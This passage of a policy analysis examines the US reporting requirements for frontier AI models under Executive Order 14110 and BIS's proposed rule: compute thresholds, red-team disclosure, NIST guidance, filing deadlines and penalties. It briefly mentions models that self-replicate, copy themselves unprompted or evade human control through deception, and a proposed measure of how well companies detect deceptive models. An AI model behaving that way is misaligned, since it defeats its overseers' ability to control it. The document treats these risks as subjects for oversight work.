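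A cluster well below the threshold could also produce a reportable model if it ran for long enough. A company using 25,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization would reach 10^26 operations in about 117 days, which is not unusually long given that Epoch AI takes 100 days as typical of the largest runs. The government needed the model threshold to learn about such a company's model, and the cluster threshold to learn about its competitors' hardware.

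One company might have had to report the model and another the cluster. OpenAI, for example, owned little computing hardware in 2024 and rented from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the company's spending. In such a case, the developer would report the training run, and the owner of the machines would report the cluster if it was large enough.

### Models trained on biological data

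The order's threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, was a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26 operations. These models are much smaller than the ones behind chatbots, and none of them would have reached the general threshold.

ESM3, a protein model that the US company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, shows how the threshold worked. EvolutionaryScale gives its size as 98 billion parameters and its training data as 771 billion unique tokens. The formula gives

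6 × (9.8 × 10^10) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 operations

but the developers reported more than 10^24 in the announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*. The formula comes out low because it needs every token the model processed, including repeats, and 771 billion is the number of different tokens. A total of 10^24 implies about 1.7 trillion tokens, so the model must have seen its data more than twice on average.

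Here the error made no difference, because even the lower figure is more than four times the order's biological threshold. Both figures are far below 10^26, so ESM3 would not have triggered a quarterly notice under the proposed rule, and BIS would have asked about it only in the separate survey. For a smaller protein model, counting only unique tokens could easily have put it below the biological threshold by mistake.

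Few biological models had passed the threshold of 10^23 operations when the order took effect. In Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the clearest case is xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it in the first half of 2023, so the order did not apply to it. Over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the compute used to train such models had been growing by eight to ten times a year. At that rate, successors to most of them would cross the threshold within about a year.

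The lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a model could learn from a large amount of such data without being covered. Meta's Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and genetic databases, but it probably fell outside the lower threshold because most of its data was text. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still not have to be reported under either threshold. Such a model might match or exceed the biological abilities of a smaller specialist model that did have to be reported.

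### Which models crossed the general threshold

The low end of BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies was plausible in September 2024, since BIS also noted that the threshold of 10^26 was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a database page from around that time, listed no model believed to exceed it. Epoch AI expected the largest models to pass 10^26 in 2024 or 2025 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year.

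xAI's Grok-3 is the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations. The database table *Compute-intensive models* gives its release date as 17 February 2025 and its estimated training compute as 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based on the training time for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Trump had revoked the order four weeks before the release, but xAI must have crossed the threshold while the order was in force. Even if all 100,000 chips had run at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization from the revocation until the release, they would have performed only about 2.4 × 10^26 operations. xAI must therefore have performed at least 2.2 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the threshold, before the revocation.

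OpenAI may have been the first to cross the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model from about May to September 2024, using between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 30–50% utilization, that implies between 0.9 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 operations. A separate Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 and marks the estimate as imprecise. That figure appears to come from the model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The hardware estimate is better evidence, so GPT-4.5 more likely than not exceeded the threshold.

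| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores; 0.9–7 × 10^26 from hardware | Uncertain; probably above the threshold |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Fairly firm |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; the range is 0.5–2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | The largest run known to Epoch AI |

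In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Leading developers publish less about training than they used to, so there may well have been larger runs since.

Forecasts give some idea of how quickly the number would have grown. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly released models above the threshold at two in April 2025 and predicted 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. The number of companies would have grown more slowly, since one developer may release several such models.

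Clusters have also exceeded their threshold. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. That is roughly 6.9 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, seven times the threshold. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in just over four days.

BIS expected this growth and planned to update the thresholds over time. Raising them would have kept the number of reports manageable, but BIS would no longer have received reports on models as large as Grok-3, even though they would have been just as capable as before.

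### Was compute the right trigger?

The main objection to the thresholds was that computing power is a poor measure of risk. Hodan Omaar made this argument in the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, while welcoming the collection of information about the AI industry. Some models that took enormous computing power might pose little threat, while a better model that took less might be far more dangerous. The center, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wanted BIS to base its thresholds on performance and revise them as AI changed. It noted that draft guidelines issued in July 2024 by the US AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, recommended assessing a model's capabilities.

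In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning methods, which it estimates can cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance about tenfold. A company that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations to reach a given performance could then reach it with roughly 2 × 10^25, which is below the reporting threshold.

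By 2025 the threshold covered some of the largest models but missed many of the most capable ones. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so most of the best models stayed below about 6.3 × 10^25, well short of the threshold. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

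As training becomes more efficient, developers can also build more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. Estimates of the efficiency gain range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 operations two years later.

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, so it can report its plans. It cannot report the performance of a model it has not trained. A performance threshold would also have given companies a reason not to test their models. Section 4.2(a) did not require any tests, so a company that did not want to report could have avoided learning that its model was above the threshold.

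Training compute also gives the government some information about a model's ability. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from a model's test scores are within a factor of about two on average, which would be impossible if compute and scores were unrelated. But Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, because they may not follow the same pattern, and these models have caused the most trouble for compute thresholds.

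*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* concludes that compute may be most useful as an initial measure for picking out models to evaluate more closely. It accepts that better data, new designs and more efficient training can improve a model without more compute. A threshold above the current frontier, which it puts at 10^26, is meant for new capabilities that are hard to predict. Models at 10^25 may already have dangerous capabilities, and a threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily.

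The proposed rule partly followed this approach. Passing a compute threshold would have required only a short notice, after which BIS would have asked for the results of red-team tests on "any developed dual-use foundation model". The definition of such a model contains no compute figure, so a company that had crossed the threshold with one large run might have had to hand over test results for its smaller and more efficient models as well. But it could have objected, because BIS also wrote that the requirements were meant for models that met its technical conditions. A company that trained a single very efficient model on rented machines would not have had to file a notice.

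The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, where many people may contribute to a model and nobody clearly owns it. This objection is weaker at 10^26 operations, because informal groups of volunteers can't pay for training on that scale. Meta clearly owned Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time.

On balance, compute was a sensible way to decide who should tell the government about a planned training run, but 10^26 was too high a threshold for deciding whose test results it should see. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify general models that may pose systemic risks. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models above that level worldwide, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. BIS could have met most of Omaar's objection by requiring a short notice for models above 10^25, then checking each model's abilities to decide which companies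 had to send full results. It would have had a few dozen more models to consider in 2025, and many more later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

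## Preparing the red-team results for disclosure

A company with a reportable model next had to decide which test results to send. Under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), companies had to report the results of "relevant" red-team tests, but the order did not define "relevant" and left the details to guidance from NIST. Until NIST developed that guidance, companies had to include any results on four subjects: biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

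### What the four subjects covered

The White House text of the order used narrow wording on biological weapons, covering help for non-state actors. In the interim period, a company that had tested its model on nerve agents, which are chemical weapons, or on problems that only a government weapons program would face, had no clear duty to report the results.

The cybersecurity part of the list covered finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. A test of whether a model could write convincing fraudulent emails did not fit that description, although such emails are a common way to steal passwords.

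The order's wording on tools was so broad that it is hard to say what it excluded. A model that books a flight or runs commands to repair a program is using software to influence real or virtual events. Read literally, the order covered a large share of the tests a developer runs on any model that can act on a computer, if those tests counted as red-teaming.

Self-replication meant a model's ability to copy itself, for example by moving its weights to another computer and running there. The interim list did not mention deception, even though the order's definition gives evading human control through deception as an example of a dangerous ability.

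Companies had to report "any red-team testing" they had conducted on these subjects, which would include early and inconclusive tests. It was less clear whether they had to report tests by outsiders. METR, a research nonprofit, had tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models before release, in partnership with their developers. A developer could have argued that it didn't have to report those tests because METR had conducted them, though a cautious one would have reported them anyway.

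Companies also had to describe any measures they took in response to the results, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, adding a filter that blocks harmful answers, or limiting who could use the model. A company that found a dangerous ability and did nothing about it still had to report the finding.

### What BIS left out of its proposed rule

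In September 2024 BIS named all four subjects in the introduction to its proposed rule, but the regulation itself refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing" and does not mention NIST's guidance. A company that read only the regulation would not have known which tests were relevant until BIS sent its questions.

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) asked BIS to restore both. It also objected to a phrase BIS had taken from the order. Companies were to describe "mitigations to improve performance" on red-team tests, but if a test measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, improving the model's performance makes it more dangerous. METR suggested "improve safety" instead.

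BIS added one topic, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models. It presented this topic as mandated by the order, but section 4.2(a)(i) lists only three items, on training, weights and test results. The addition would have let BIS ask about matters that no red-team test had covered, which was useful because the order did not require companies to run red-team tests.

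### A duty to report tests, but not to run them

Wasil, Smith and colleagues noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that the order did not require companies to do any safety testing. They still thought the reports could alert the government to an unexpected problem. But a company that tested thoroughly would have had more problems to report than one that did not.

Suppose three companies train equally capable models, each able to write working exploits for common software.

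- Company A has a skilled team test its model for three months. The team discovers the ability, and the company reports it.
- Company B asks its chatbot 100 blunt questions about hacking. The chatbot refuses 98 of them, and the company reports a refusal rate of 98%.
- Company C runs no cyber tests and has no results to report.

All three companies have complied with the order. Officials reading their reports would probably worry most about Company A, the only one that knows what its model can do.

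Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warned that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, because a report can damage a developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. But they also expected mandatory reporting to discourage developers from sacrificing safety for speed, because outsiders could check the developers' claims.

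Which effect is stronger depends largely on how officials treat a missing result. If they take it to mean there is no problem, companies gain by not testing. If they ask why the company did not test, Company C is worse off than Company A.

The largest developers were unlikely to stop testing altogether. Most had promised in 2023 to red-team their models, and they needed to know about dangerous abilities for their own sake. BIS would have kept their answers confidential, and the order set no penalty for a bad result. A developer was more likely to run a weak test, as Company B did, because it takes little effort, lets the developer keep its promise to red-team and usually produces a reassuring number.

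BIS could not easily have ordered companies to run tests, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a power to obtain information. But BIS could have asked all companies whether they had tested each of the four subjects, how much effort they had made, and why they had left any out. The proposed rule allowed such questions because it did not limit BIS to the listed topics.

Kolt and colleagues also suggested a law that would protect companies from liability for what they report, as some environmental and financial laws do, and punish those that misreport negligently or deliberately. They suggested that independent auditors could help detect false reports. These measures would have made honest reporting safer for Company A, but only the auditors might have noticed how weak Company B's test was.

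### NIST's draft guidance

NIST AI 800-1, written by the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, came closest to the guidance the order called for. The institute published a first draft on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* described it as voluntary best practices for preventing the deliberate misuse of models.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of the guidelines, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST released a longer second draft on 15 January 2025, with new appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days later. The comment period ran until 15 March, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

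It is therefore unclear whether the interim period ever ended. The four subjects applied "prior to the development of guidance" by NIST, and the order did not specify whether a draft was enough. METR wrote in October 2024 that NIST had issued the guidance, while acknowledging that it was still a draft. BIS had used the four subjects a month earlier, so a careful company would have kept reporting on them until the order ended.

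#### What the institute asked developers to measure

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes between what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. A model may be able to write an exploit but refuse to do so. Testing only for refusals does not show what the model could do if someone stole its weights and removed the safeguards.

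To measure a model's ability, the institute advised developers to get the best performance they could out of it. This work, called elicitation, might include improving the prompts, fine-tuning the model for the task, or giving it scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in steps. If a real attacker could put more effort into elicitation than the testers had, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the result. Developers should also check whether the test questions appeared in the training data, because a model that has memorized the answers will seem more capable than it is.

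A developer could start with quick automated tests and stop there if they clearly showed that a model lacked a dangerous ability. If the results were inconclusive or suggested a risk, the developer should move on to slower, more precise tests.

To measure safeguards, the institute wanted a red team with relevant expertise, enough time and a clear goal. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and its members should have no incentive to fail. The institute suggested testing the model with and without safeguards, and finding the lowest level of access the team needed to succeed. If a developer then added safeguards, it should consider repeating the exercise.

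The draft also lists what developers should document. The most useful items for a report to BIS were:

- the tasks used to test for each kind of misuse, the results, and a sample of the test data
- the method, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test
- the connection between the tasks and real misuse, including the uncertainties
- the red team's goal, expertise, resources, time and level of access
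- the team's degree of success and its own interpretation of the outcome
- the safeguards in place, with any evidence that they work

The institute recognized that some of this would be sensitive, and suggested that a developer might share it only with national security authorities.

#### Could AI 800-1 have been the reporting standard?

These lists were detailed enough for BIS to turn into a questionnaire, and companies that followed the guidance would have had most of the answers on file. But the lists were examples of good documentation, and a company could follow other practices it thought more suitable. The institute set no minimum number of tests and no threshold for an alarming result.

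The draft also covered the four subjects unevenly. It had whole appendices on biological and cyber misuse, but it treated tool use mainly as a way of testing a model, for example by giving it a computer to work on. It covered self-replication least well because it dealt only with deliberate misuse. That would include a criminal telling a model to spread across a network, but not a model copying itself without being told to.

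The Software & Information Industry Association wanted the institute to go more slowly. In its comment on the first draft, it asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" wherever the institute had no technical guidance for them. The institute called the methods nascent. It warned that testers may be unable to imitate a real attacker, and that a good score on one task may not carry over to a similar-looking one.

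Those are good reasons not to require particular tests, but weaker reasons not to require reporting. A company can describe an immature test accurately, and officials need the description more when the method is unreliable. BIS could have kept the testing practices voluntary and made the documentation mandatory for any tests a company chose to run. It would have needed to write its own questions on self-replication.

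NIST's later guidance has focused on tests that are easier to standardize. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on running automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary and covers only these benchmarks, though NIST expects to issue guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing.

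### One cyber test, reported in two ways

The following example is invented. A company gives its model 40 programs, each with a hidden security flaw, and asks it to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. The company could report the result in one line:

*Cyber exploitation test: 12.5%.*

An official could conclude very little from this line. It leaves out which model was tested, whether the model was refusing to help, how hard the programs were, and how hard the testers tried. A high score could be good or bad, since 12.5% could be the share of programs the model exploited or the share of requests it refused.

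A fuller report of the same testing might contain the following.

| Item | Entry in the report | What an official can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version on sale since June, and the same model without safeguards | The results apply to the current product |
| Tasks | 40 programs, all written after the training data was collected | The model had probably not memorized the answers |
| Safeguards off, little effort | One simple prompt per program: 5 of 40 exploited (12.5%) | What a quick test finds |
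| Safeguards off, full effort | Tools, improved prompts and ten attempts per program: 14 of 40 (35%) | What someone with stolen weights might achieve |
| Human baseline | With four hours per program, students exploited 4 of 40 and professionals 22 of 40 | The model did better than novices but worse than experts |
| Safeguards on | Five specialists spent two weeks trying to get around the safeguards: 11 of 40 (27.5%) | The safeguards gave little protection against a determined user |
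| Mitigation | A new filter that blocks exploit code | What the company changed |
| Retest | A new team with the same time and access: 3 of 40 (7.5%) | The filter helped but did not remove the risk |

The company could truthfully have put 12.5%, 35%, 27.5% or 7.5% in its one-line report. The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, although the tasks and the underlying model are the same.

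The fuller report should also give the uncertainty that comes from using only 40 programs. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, a rough 95% range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 40, this gives 0.35 ± 0.15, or between 20% and 50%. The company would need about 350 programs to narrow the range to five percentage points either way. The formula is inaccurate for rates close to zero, so the retest needs the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 3% to 20%. The 7.5% result therefore does not prove that the filter stops nine attempts out of ten.

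These ranges assume that the 40 programs resemble a random sample of the software an attacker would target. They also treat every program as equally informative, although some are much harder than others. In a NIST report on benchmark statistics, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use models that estimate each item's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in scores.

The fuller report would help officials make several decisions. Because the model does well without safeguards, they would want to know how the company protects its weights, which item (B) already required it to report. The comparison with students suggests that the model could help inexperienced attackers, but a direct test would give students the model and measure their improvement. Because attacks on the safeguards succeeded, officials would have reason to ask whether the company had sold the product without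 the filter, and for how long.

Officials could not tell from the report whether the model could break into a well-defended company network, because a break-in takes many steps besides writing an exploit. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised using some tests, such as "capture the flag" exercises, only to compare a model with another model or with people. In these exercises, a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the 40 programs were real software in wide use, the result would be more direct evidence of danger.

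A biology test needs the same entries, but it is harder to make realistic because nobody can safely ask volunteers to make a weapon. The institute suggested safe substitutes, such as measuring how well a model helps people produce a harmless organism with similar properties. A company that used a substitute would have to explain in its report why it thought the substitute task was about as difficult as the real one.

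### What METR and Palisade Research asked for

METR did not want to leave the choice of results entirely to companies. Its comment suggested specific tests and assessments that BIS could ask about, including these:

| Area | Results METR suggested |
|---|---|
| Biology | Scores on two public benchmarks, one covering hazardous knowledge and the other research skills; how much a model helps people plan a biological weapon |
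| Cyberattacks | Success on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges; accuracy in detecting software flaws |
| Self-replication and AI research | Performance on self-replication tasks; a score on machine learning engineering problems; a staff survey on how much faster AI progress will become in the next year |
| Autonomy | The length of task a model can complete alone; success in fixing real software problems |
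| Evading control | How reliably the company's methods detect a deceptive model |

For biology and cyberattacks, METR also wanted to know how often testers managed to extract harmful information by getting around the safeguards.

Public benchmarks would have let BIS compare companies, which is impossible when each company designs its own test. The comparison works only if the companies make a similar effort, so METR asked for details of the method with some of the results. For studies of how much a model helps people, these details included the participants' experience, the time they had, the scaffolding, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. For the machine learning problems, they were the time allowed and the number of attempts.

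Benchmarks also go out of date as models improve, and their questions can end up in training data. METR expected new tests to supplement or replace the ones it named. It suggested the named tests for the survey, not for the regulation, so BIS could have changed them without a new rule.

METR's list was long, but SIIA (2024) warned in its comment on the proposed rule that such broad questions could produce an overwhelming volume of data and make the information less valuable to BIS. SIIA asked BIS to streamline the survey.

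Palisade Research, an AI safety group, proposed a short summary form that would have partly addressed this concern. Companies would submit it with their red-team results, highlighting what mattered most for defense in language that readers without technical training could understand. A senior official could then read two pages and leave the details to specialists.

Palisade's other four requests were for information that test results might not contain:

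- a channel through which employees could tell BIS, ideally anonymously and with protection from retaliation, that their company's reports were misleading
- quarterly interviews with employees from several teams
- companies' best estimates of when they or others would develop models with particular dangerous abilities
- notice within five days of any major improvement with imminent implications for national defense

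IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also proposed a voluntary way for individual staff and third parties to report.

The employee channel and the interviews were the most promising ways to address weak tests. An engineer at Company B would know that 100 blunt questions were not a serious attempt, even though the reported figure was true. Forecasts would have been less reliable, but a company could provide them without having run a test. The five-day notice would still have depended on the company looking for improvements.

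### Who else should see the results

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, noted that the order did not specify what the reports had to contain. They proposed three categories of information: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Under their system, developers would send details of development, such as training data and hardware, only to government, but would also share test results and mitigations with other developers and independent experts.

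Developers would receive their competitors' safety information only if they contributed their own. A company that learned how a rival's safeguards had failed could check its own model for the same weakness. Under the 2023 order, companies reported to the government but had no right to receive anything in return.

The proposal includes sample lists for biology and cybersecurity that are more specific than the order. For a biology test, developers would describe the size and skills of the testing team, the scaffolding, and any fine-tuning. They would also report how much better the model performed than methods that do not use AI. This comparison corresponds to the human baseline in the cybersecurity example and shows whether a dangerous answer gives an attacker anything new.

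According to Kolt and colleagues, leading developers, including the makers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini, were already publishing some of this information in 2024. But a public document has to leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the exact method that defeated a safeguard. A confidential report can include them if the recipient can protect them. Kolt and colleagues therefore wanted any agency receiving such reports to have strong information security and enough technical skill to understand them.

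BIS could not have adopted the whole system, because Section 705 restricts the disclosure of what companies submit and would have prevented BIS from routinely passing one developer's results to another. BIS could have used the sample lists in its own questions and left developers to share safety findings with one another voluntarily.

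## Filing under the proposed rule: notices, questions and deadlines

Under the proposed rule, companies would have reported red-team results only in response to questions from BIS. A company would first have emailed BIS a short notice of a large training run or computing cluster. BIS would then have sent its questions, some of them about red-team tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The Federal Register text sets out these steps and deadlines but leaves several important points open.

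### Who had to file

The duty applied to all "covered U.S. persons", including universities, foreign branches and US citizens living abroad. The London branch of a California company would have had to report a large training run. A London subsidiary formed under English law apparently would not, although its American employees were themselves covered persons.

It is unclear what BIS wanted from those individuals. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked what BIS would require of an American programmer who had contributed in their free time to an open-source model that later crossed the threshold. The programmer might not know who started the project or what its plans were, and would probably have no control over it. The proposed rule does not address this case. It defines "knowledge" by reference to the export control regulations but never uses the word again, so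 BIS may have dropped a provision limiting the duty to people who knew about a run.

The existing survey regulations, which appear on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* page, would have helped some of these people. They let BIS excuse anyone with no physical presence in the United States, or any company that has been in business for less than a year, from answering its questions. The second exemption is odd for an industry where a new company can buy a very large cluster.

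### The steps and deadlines

1. The company emails BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, listing the applicable activities it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company must answer all of them within 30 calendar days of receiving them.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS tells the company, which has 14 calendar days to resubmit. This repeats until nothing is missing.
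4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven calendar days to reply and can ask for more time.
5. When the company has no applicable activities left to report, it emails BIS a statement saying so on each quarterly date. After seven such statements in a row, it can stop until it has something new to report.

BIS had no deadline for sending its questions. The proposed rule mentions extensions only for clarifications, but the existing regulations allow them for any request for information under part 702, usually for no more than two weeks. So a company could probably have extended the 30-day deadline to 44 days. Asking for an extension does not suspend the original deadline.

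Several organizations objected to filing by email. METR wanted BIS to publish an encryption key so that nobody could intercept the notices. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by the trade group SIIA, warned against emailing an encrypted file and then its password, because anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure government web portal as a model.

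### One training run, from decision to last statement

Suppose a developer decides in March to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August, and has no other large runs or clusters. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March, year 1 | The company decides to start the run on 4 August |
| 15 April | First notice, covering plans up to 15 October |
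| 22 April | BIS sends its questions |
| 22 May | Answers due |
| 2 June | BIS tells the company that an answer is missing |
| 16 June | Corrected answers due |
| 23 June | BIS asks for a clarification |
| 30 June | Clarification due |
| 15 July | Second notice, because the run is still planned |
| 4 August | The run begins |
| 15 October | Third notice, because the run is under way |
| 30 November | The run ends, and the company plans no more |
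| 15 January, year 2 | First statement that there is nothing to report |
| 15 April, year 2, to 15 April, year 3 | Five more quarterly statements |
| 15 July, year 3 | Seventh and last statement |

The company files ten times over 27 months for a run that lasted less than four months. The second and third notices could each lead to another set of questions. If the company planned another large run before July of year 3, it would have to file a new notice, and the count of seven would start again.

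### What the text left open

#### Past activity

BIS's introduction to the proposed rule describes quarterly reports on activities "that occurred during that quarter" and those planned for the next six months. The regulation applies to a company that "engages in, or plans" an applicable activity, but requires it to identify only planned activities. Egan, Simon and colleagues, in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a note from the law firm Skadden, interpreted the duty as covering both past and planned activities. The filing dates support their interpretation, because BIS gave 15 April as the date for the first quarter, which makes more sense for a report on the three months just ended.

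If past activity counted, the company in the example would have to file a fourth notice on 15 January, because its run continued into November. Its last statement would then be due on 15 October of year 3.

The narrower reading would have left two gaps. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. So a company could decide on 16 April to start such a run, finish it in May, and have no planned activity to declare on 15 July.

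The other gap is that BIS might never have received red-team results for the final model unless it sent a separate survey. In the example, BIS's last questions follow the notice of 15 October, and the answers would be due before the model was finished unless BIS took more than two weeks to send the questions. The January statement that there is nothing to report triggers no questions. This gap would have mattered less for the largest developers, which usually have another run planned and so would have received questions every quarter.

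#### Plans and earlier reports

Mozilla asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity. A startup may discuss a huge training run long before it has the money for one. BIS left companies to decide instead of picking a definite event, such as approving the budget or reserving the machines.

The proposed rule also left unclear whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it already owned. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, while the proposed rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, which suggests a single event. BIS's introduction says that companies with no changes since their last report could send a simple notification, but the regulation has no such provision. The trade groups SIIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked BIS to clarify this.

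#### The questions

BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics: training activities, model weights, red-team results, and other information on safety, reliability or national security. Bullock concluded that this would give BIS extremely broad powers to collect information.

Section 705 requires the government to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and to make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The existing survey regulations repeat both conditions. These conditions would have stopped BIS from asking about a company's unrelated products, but BIS could probably still have asked about almost anything to do with the company's AI models.

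The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, recommended that BIS add computing clusters to the list as an explicit topic (MIRI, 2024). Companies had to notify BIS of their clusters, but none of the four topics covered where a cluster was or how its owner used it. BIS could still have asked about these details because the list was open-ended.

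### How much work it would have been

BIS estimated that the proposed rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected at most 15 companies to respond, which would average 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter. If only five responded, the average would be 1,000 hours a year. The 333-hour figure is therefore the lowest average the estimate allows, although the Chamber of Commerce described it as the maximum BIS had in mind for each company.

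CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all said the estimate was too low, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber said reporting would require work from staff who manage computing infrastructure, build models, run evaluations and red-team tests, and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as the lawyers who support them. Split among these five teams, 83 hours is about two days each. That seems too little for a company answering detailed technical questions for the first time, though later reports would have been quicker to prepare.

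Most of the work of filing under the proposed rule would have gone into answering the Commerce Department's questions. Bullock wrote that the rule required little more than an email or two every few months, which is true of the notices alone.

Even a much larger reporting burden would have cost little compared with training a model. If BIS's estimate of the hours were ten times too low and staff time cost $200 an hour, each company would spend about $670,000 a year. A training run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million H100 hours at 40% utilization, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A year of reporting would add less than half a percent to that. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) likewise called the compliance costs minimal compared with those of developing large models.

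The companies had a better argument about time. If BIS asked for one correction and one clarification each quarter, the three deadlines would total 51 of the quarter's about 91 days. The people answering would often be the same specialists who test the models.

### Penalties

Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, gives the possible criminal penalty as a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Under section 705, a court can impose both. The penalty applies only to someone who "willfully" fails to comply, so neither Mozilla's volunteer programmer nor a company that miscounted its training compute in good faith would have had much to fear.

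BIS would probably have started with civil measures. It can subpoena the missing information, and if the company refuses, the government can ask a federal district court to order the company to comply. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court. Section 706 of the act also lets the government seek an injunction against anyone who is violating the act or is about to.

A $10,000 fine would not deter a company that spends $140 million on a training run. A court order would be much harder to ignore, and executives might worry about prison. Section 707 of the act also protects anyone who obeys a rule from liability for resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

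The Paperwork Reduction Act might have given companies a technical defense. It bars penalties for ignoring a government information request that lacks a valid approval number from the Office of Management and Budget. BIS planned to rely on its existing approval for industry surveys, but a later Federal Register notice lists their frequency as "on occasion". A separate approval for permanent quarterly reports would have been safer.

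### What companies and advocacy groups wanted changed

BIS specifically asked for comments on the quarterly schedule. The companies and their trade groups wanted fewer reports, while AI safety groups wanted some events reported sooner. One of the safety groups, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, set out its proposals in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024).

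| Organization | Regular reports | Related request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice a year | More time to answer questions |
| CCIA | Once or twice a year | 60 days to answer questions |
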